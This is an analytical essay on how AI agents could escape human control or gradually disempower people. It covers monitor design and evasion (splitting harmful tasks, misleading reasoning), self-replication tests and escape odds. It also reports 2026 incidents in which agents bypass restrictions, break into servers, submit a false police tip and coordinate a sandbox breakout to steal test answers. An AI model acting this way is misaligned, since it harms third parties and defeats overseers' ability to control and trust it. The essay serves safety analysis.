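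This reply is weaker if a model can tell a test from real work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading models increasingly can. All 10,000 copies might then pass a test but fail to meet the same standard in real use. Copies can also become different from one another as they gain different experience. For uploads, Shulman suggested that each copy could agree to be deleted after a limited time. An agent that starts every job with an empty context window has a similar safeguard, as long as its saved notes don't carry those changes into the next job.

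### Work that outruns human review

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Amodei's figures give an idea of the scale. He expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, a million copies would do ten million hours of work, or 5,000 working years, during a one-hour committee meeting. This is an upper limit, since Amodei notes that the physical world and other software may respond slowly. For example, an agent may have to wait a day for a bank transfer to clear.

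An AI monitor can read every action as quickly as agents propose it. It can pause any suspicious action until a person reviews it, so the monitor doesn't have to reach a final verdict. This slows the agent down where its speed is dangerous.

False alarms make it expensive to monitor many agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and the monitor wrongly pauses one action in a thousand. People then have 10,000 harmless actions to review every day. At five minutes each, that takes more than 100 full-time reviewers. A firm could save most of their pay by making the monitor more lenient, so the cost of reviewing false alarms also affects safety.

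Adding a second monitor helps little if it is a copy of the first, because both may miss the same harmful actions.

Parallelism also lets agents divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. People already get some harmful answers out of chatbots by breaking a request into small steps. A monitor that watches one agent at a time would miss this, so monitors have to compare what different agents are doing.

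### From a bad decision to an act

If a model without tools produces a terrible plan, a person still has to carry it out, but an agent with access to a company's payments can carry out such a plan itself, perhaps before anyone has read it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three features of an agent's environment that affect the risk. Criticality is the importance of the systems it deals with, such as a power grid. Access is what it can reach, such as the internet and other programs. Permissions are the actions it is allowed to take, such as running code or moving money. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to escape control, while an agent that manages cloud computers might be able to start copies of itself on them. Tools also expose an agent to attackers, who can hide instructions in a web page that the agent may read and follow instead of its user's.

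The best reply is that owners can withdraw permissions, which is easier than removing a skill from a model. For example, they can let an agent see invoices without letting it pay them. This works only if someone notices the danger in time, and an agent may use the permissions it has to gain others. If it can browse the web and run code, it might open an account nobody meant it to have. Restrictions also cost money, and competition may push firms to loosen them.

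Withdrawing a permission becomes harder as people come to depend on the agent. An electricity company that no longer employs anyone who can balance the grid can't simply switch off the agent that does it. Gradual dependence can therefore weaken one of the main defences against a sudden escape.

### Recall and tirelessness

Recall helps a system carry a plan from one session to the next, but it also helps overseers. Today's agents carry plans over mainly through notes and files, which overseers can read. A full record of every action also makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

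Tirelessness lets a system keep trying while its overseers sleep. If each attempt to escape has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance. But every attempt may also give the system away. If a monitor catches 1 percent of attempts and the first catch ends the run, the chance of escaping before getting caught is about

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.01}\approx 9\%$$

however long the system keeps trying. Doubling the monitor's success rate would nearly halve that chance, while letting the agent run for another month would hardly change it.

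### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI escapes. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and consumers, who get much of their money from work, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to co-operate.

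If AI does the work, people have less influence over employers and governments. Workers lose their wages and can no longer threaten to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil revenue. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

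Kulveit and colleagues then argue that these problems reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on it just as it stops needing them. Eventually, people may be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to obtain food, even though no AI system planned this.

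Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. The clearest is what Kulveit and colleagues call "scalability asymmetries": firms can copy AI for the cost of compute, run it without fatigue and update it faster than people can retrain. Many of the taxes and rules that apply to employing people also don't apply to using agents. And people who expect AI to take over a trade have less reason to learn it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

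Gradual loss of control therefore happens through displacement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs.

There are small signs that people are handing over decisions. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals about twice as often as beginners do, but they can turn approvals back on whenever they like. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegation and dependence would permanently disempower people only if they also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence.

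They could lose those means without ever deciding to. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this as natural selection among people. In a normal generation, people who depend on AI have one child each, and people who stay independent of it have slightly fewer, $1-c$. When AI fails, only the independent people have children. A family line in which a share $x$ of members are independent therefore grows by a factor of $1-cx$ in normal generations and $(1-c)x$ in failures. If failures occur in a fraction $f$ of generations, and $f$ is smaller than $c$, long-run growth is highest at

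$$x = \frac{f}{c}$$

If staying independent of AI carries a 10 percent disadvantage and AI fails once every hundred generations, a tenth of each family stays independent. If AI becomes ten times as reliable, only a hundredth does. That may be too few to restrain AI, even though each family has done what is best for its own growth.

Human evolution is far too slow for this to matter soon, but competition between firms could have a similar effect within a few years. A hospital that pays staff to practise working without AI has higher costs than its competitors until the AI fails. That expense becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more reliable.

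### Critics of the gradual argument

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, agrees in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people may stop earning wages. But he argues that the income from AI's work would go to people because they own the capital, and that they could have AI invest that income. Even if AIs earned wages, copying could drive those wages down to the cost of compute, as in Hanson's model. Copyability would then help AI take people's jobs while preventing it from becoming rich.

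Davidson also doubts that the most powerful people would lose control. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were heading for disaster, and they are few enough to agree on a response. He therefore thinks the argument leads either to a small elite holding power or to the familiar problem of AI with bad aims. If developers give AI the aims they intend, he guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

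Rule by a small elite isn't loss of control in the strict sense, because its members could still stop the AI, but for everyone else the difference might be slight. Ownership also protects people less than Davidson suggests, because it depends on a government to enforce property rights, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account that government no longer needs most of its citizens.

His stronger objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond, with AI to help them. But this depends on people recognising the problem, and they may not if each step looks like progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and apparent prosperity to hide the loss of influence for a long time.

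Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since an AI with good aims might make better ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this by distinguishing control over AI systems from control over the things people care about. An airline passenger, for example, chooses the destination without flying the plane, though the comparison holds only while the passenger can choose another airline.

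Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects serious social conflict before AI has spread everywhere. Such conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

The historical record supports him on this, but many past movements succeeded because someone needed their members' work. A strike by translators has little force once agents do the translating, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a crowd. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early. The payroll evidence suggests that most employees still have this leverage, although some freelancers have already lost it.

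### Which advantages each route needs

The removal test also applies to loss of control. Nobody has measured how much harder each route to it would become without a given advantage, so the entries below are judgments based on the arguments so far.

| Advantage removed | Sudden route | Gradual route |
|---|---|---|
| Copyability | Much harder, because one shutdown ends the system | Much slower, because every agent needs its own costly training |
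| Tool access | Much harder, because the system has to persuade people to act for it | Slower, though people can still follow its advice |
| Speed | Harder, because people have time to respond | Little change if agents stay cheap |
| Parallelism | Harder, because there is less activity to watch | Much slower, because agents cost more and do less |
| Recall | Harder, because long plans fall apart | Slower, because agents know less about each firm |
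| Tirelessness | Little change where monitors work | Slightly slower, because agents do less work per machine |

Speed matters mainly for a sudden loss of control. A gradual loss doesn't depend on it as much, since an insurer will hand its claims to a cheap agent even if the agent works at human pace. Parallelism has more effect on a gradual loss, because agents are cheap largely because they can serve many customers at once.

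Copyability matters on both routes, for different reasons. On the gradual route, the provider makes the copies and customers want them, so limits on self-copying would make an escape harder but wouldn't slow the gradual route. Tool access also matters on both, but people can hand power to an AI that has no tools, for example when a politician asks it which laws to pass.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with the goal of improving people's welfare could find it rational to weaken their ability to overrule it. People would then have formal authority but little real influence, as in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. This outcome would not depend on cheap labour or on competition between firms or countries, and limiting the AI's permissions might do more to prevent it than slowing the AI's adoption.

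### How expert assessments treat the advantages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't rank the six advantages, and experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control. The report lists seven relevant capabilities, which don't include speed. One is making and maintaining copies, and another is acting autonomously, which includes using many tools. The other five are skills rather than structural advantages: deception, persuasion, evading oversight, working out what people believe, and recognising one's own situation.

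Tool access is more prominent among the features of an agent's surroundings, where two of the three, access and permissions, concern it. This emphasis partly reflects the chapter's focus on systems that actively undermine control. The chapter leaves gradual dependence mostly to a separate discussion of human autonomy, and a list built around that route to losing control would probably give more space to price. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, includes ways of assessing loss-of-control risk among the research still to be done.

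The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used evidence from before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems couldn't yet work independently for long enough to cause loss of control. That conclusion is out of date because time horizons have since grown. Their growth removes one reason for thinking that a system couldn't escape, but it doesn't show that a system could escape or would try to.

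## Tests and incidents that bear on loss of control

To escape by copying itself, an AI system would need hardware, money to pay for it and a copy of its own weights. In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published RepliBench, which tests such steps separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces AISI's results from that year, which cover Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both models did well at obtaining compute but were less consistent at the other tasks.

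### Parts of self-replication

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI's finding that models' measured capability on self-replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The 60 percent average doesn't show how close a model is to replicating, which depends more on its weakest step. Suppose replication takes four steps. A model that succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time completes all four about 13 percent of the time. A model that succeeds at three of them 80 percent of the time and never at the fourth also averages 60 percent, but it can't replicate at all.

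A second 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues (a different group from the Pan and colleagues who surveyed deployed agents), used a few longer scenarios instead of many short tasks. It found signs that models could replicate, while Black and colleagues found that models fell short of replicating. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, treats the two results as weak evidence in opposite directions. No model in either study kept replicating without human help while also acquiring resources, avoiding detection and adding compute.

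*SOCK* (2025) grades models by level of replication and persistence rather than pass or fail. The models work through typed commands in a reproducible setting, which makes scores easy to compare. But the setting leaves out much of what would stop a real escape, such as a cloud provider closing an unpaid account.

In the most recent of these tests, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) found that models can break into computers and copy themselves without a person directing them. This is a bigger step than obtaining compute in a test, although a copy has escaped only if it keeps running after the computer's owner notices it. The paper also predicts that each generation of models will bring self-replication closer to working on cheap, widely available hardware. That would weaken one of the main obstacles to escape, the need for scarce data-centre chips to run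 leading models fast.

People could release a self-replicating agent on purpose, and according to the paper, even groups with few resources may soon be able to. To escape on its own initiative, an agent would have to attempt it as well as be capable of it. Models have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but usually after something specific in the set-up prompted them. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts, even as capability rose twelvefold. This is reassuring, though less so if the models could tell they were being tested.

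### Working around restrictions on real websites

An agent with web access can do harm without copying itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

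Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes some of these incidents. One agent, working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Another needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and broke into the server when it couldn't reach the tool.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of the actions it disclosed "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". To know how often agents do this, we would also need to count the times they met a restriction and stopped. Fifty workarounds would be alarming out of 100 encounters with a restriction, but much less so out of a million.

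Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip after Anthropic told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not using forms in general. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

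Anthropic's interpretation is that the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, it didn't work around a restriction, because no rule covered what it did. An employee, though, would know not to send invented evidence to the police even without a rule against it. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

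Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This wouldn't have stopped the agent in the statistics project, which was internal work and not an evaluation. For such work, Anthropic is moving its agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It has also built software that blocked every case in the report, but that is a weak test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

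Turning off internet access also makes the evaluations less informative. A model tested only on copies of websites may behave differently on real ones, and its developer would then learn about the difference from customers.

### Nine runs out of 43

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 11 and 35 percent.

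This rate applies to unusual conditions. AISI had asked the model to carry out an attack, had deliberately left internet access on, and was testing it without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. An agent that processes invoices faces none of these conditions. Still, a short test can easily miss such behaviour. At a rate of 21 percent, it would be absent from all of five runs 31 percent of the time.

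Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, so a model that believed its target was simulated wasn't defying anyone by attacking it.

Anthropic tested this explanation by editing one transcript to give stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. So a mistaken belief can't fully explain the behavior, at least in that transcript. But Anthropic also found that the models stuck to the exercise, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop. Each incident involved a single agent, so none of the break-ins required parallelism.

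### Hundreds of agents and a message board

Parallelism played a part in an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model used only internally. The agents ran in a sandbox with no internet connection and with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they did this to cheat on the test by stealing its answers.

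METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned online explainer, reports that 1,206 agents were involved in some way and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

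A message board makes a large group of agents more dangerous than the same number working separately. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of the sandbox, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Without communication, one or two agents would typically get out. If the first to succeed can post its method, hundreds of others can use it, including agents that could never have found it themselves. OpenAI's report acknowledges that communication between agents can create risk, but doesn't treat it as a problem in itself.

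The intrusion depended on the agents' skill as well as their number. OpenAI attributes it mainly to the research model, the more skilled of the two. Willison quotes earlier results on ExploitGym, the test the agents were trying to cheat on. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of its 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and agent program solved fewer than 15. Even a thousand copies of one of the weaker models might have posted very little that was useful to each other.

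Persistence also helped the agents. OpenAI describes it as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. A firm that leaves an agent to work overnight wants it to try another approach when the first one fails. But if the agent is willing to try approaches that its operator has ruled out, working overnight also gives it more time to try them. That willingness comes from how developers train the model, not from its tirelessness.

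### Tool access, volume or slow detection

| Incident | How agents reached outside systems | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | Configuration error | Anthropic found the earliest case, from January, in August |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | AISI had left internet access on | AISI published a report on 4 August |
| False police tip | The task involved live websites | Anthropic found it after 72 days |
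| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents broke out of the sandbox | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents on 21 July |

Tool access mattered most to whether these actions happened. Without a way to submit forms, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have written the same false tip, but only Anthropic would have seen it. In the first three incidents, people had given the agents internet access, deliberately or by mistake. The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying in this respect, because OpenAI had tried to withhold access and the agents obtained it anyway.

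Slow detection had the most effect on what happened after the model sent the false tip. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, a delay the police called "unacceptable". If a detective had acted on the tip in July, nobody could have warned the department that it was invented. Faster detection would have allowed a prompt correction, but only a check before submission would have stopped the model from sending the tip.

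The volume of activity helps explain why detection was slow. To look for further break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Reading those at five minutes each would take one person more than 380 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The timing of the checks also contributed to the delay. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, points out that the October cases emerged from a review that began in July, not from real-time monitoring.

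The agents' speed made little difference in these cases. A person might need three minutes to fill in the police form and a model perhaps a few seconds, but both are very short compared with 72 days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days and followed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's agents had begun communicating with each other in unexpected ways in May, and they caused an outage in early July. Agents working several times more slowly might still have finished before anyone stopped them.

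Speed could matter much more where a supervisor is watching and ready to stop the agent. OpenAI says the system-level guardrails in its products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If that is right, the attack lasted for days because those guardrails weren't running in the test environment. The four incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether a fast agent could act faster than a working monitor could respond.

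### When copies make the same mistake

A second monitor adds little if it misses the same harmful actions as the first. Measuring how much two monitors' mistakes overlap requires a set of actions already known to be harmful.

In a small test of this kind, Claude found all four known incidents again during Anthropic's large scan. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47 percent. The test was also easier than it appears, because AI agents had found the first three incidents, so these were of a kind AI can recognise. If Claude tends to overlook some other kind of misbehaviour, neither search would have revealed it. Anthropic could learn more by hiding a few hundred staged incidents among the transcripts and comparing how many Claude, another company's model and human reviewers each miss.

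Copies of a model don't always behave alike. In AISI's test, the same model overstepped its scope in nine runs and stayed within it in 34. A flaw that copies share may therefore be a tendency rather than an identical response, and it shows up only over many runs.

The OpenAI agents' behaviour looks more uniform. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, at least 20 agents asked themselves whether to join the attack or other cheating, and three considered warning people. METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents tried to warn anyone. If 1,200 employees had learned that their colleagues were breaking into another company, at least one would probably have told a manager.

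The agents could read each other's messages, so their 1,200 decisions were not independent, and some may have followed the group. The explainer also covers only agents with some involvement, out of thousands that OpenAI tested, so it leaves out any that ignored the message board and continued with the test. Giving fresh copies the same invitation to join, one at a time and without messages from others, would show how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the group.

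### Doubts inside the companies

OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

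Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. One is that training that rewards models for passing tests also makes them better at cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The other is that the most advanced models increasingly reach conclusions without writing out their reasoning, or write a version that misleads the people monitoring them. This second problem would make a full record of an agent's activity less useful to its overseers, because the agent's stated reasons could be false.

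The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff. The report contains no test results showing how often containment fails. But the sources may have seen models that outsiders haven't, and the documented attack on Hugging Face fits their account.

OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose training it delayed to allow more work on security.

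The companies' staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop customers from running copies, but the companies would still run many themselves, often with access to valuable systems. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Keeping models internal also makes outside checks harder, and those checks can be useful even before they begin. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. The company found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material to share with METR.
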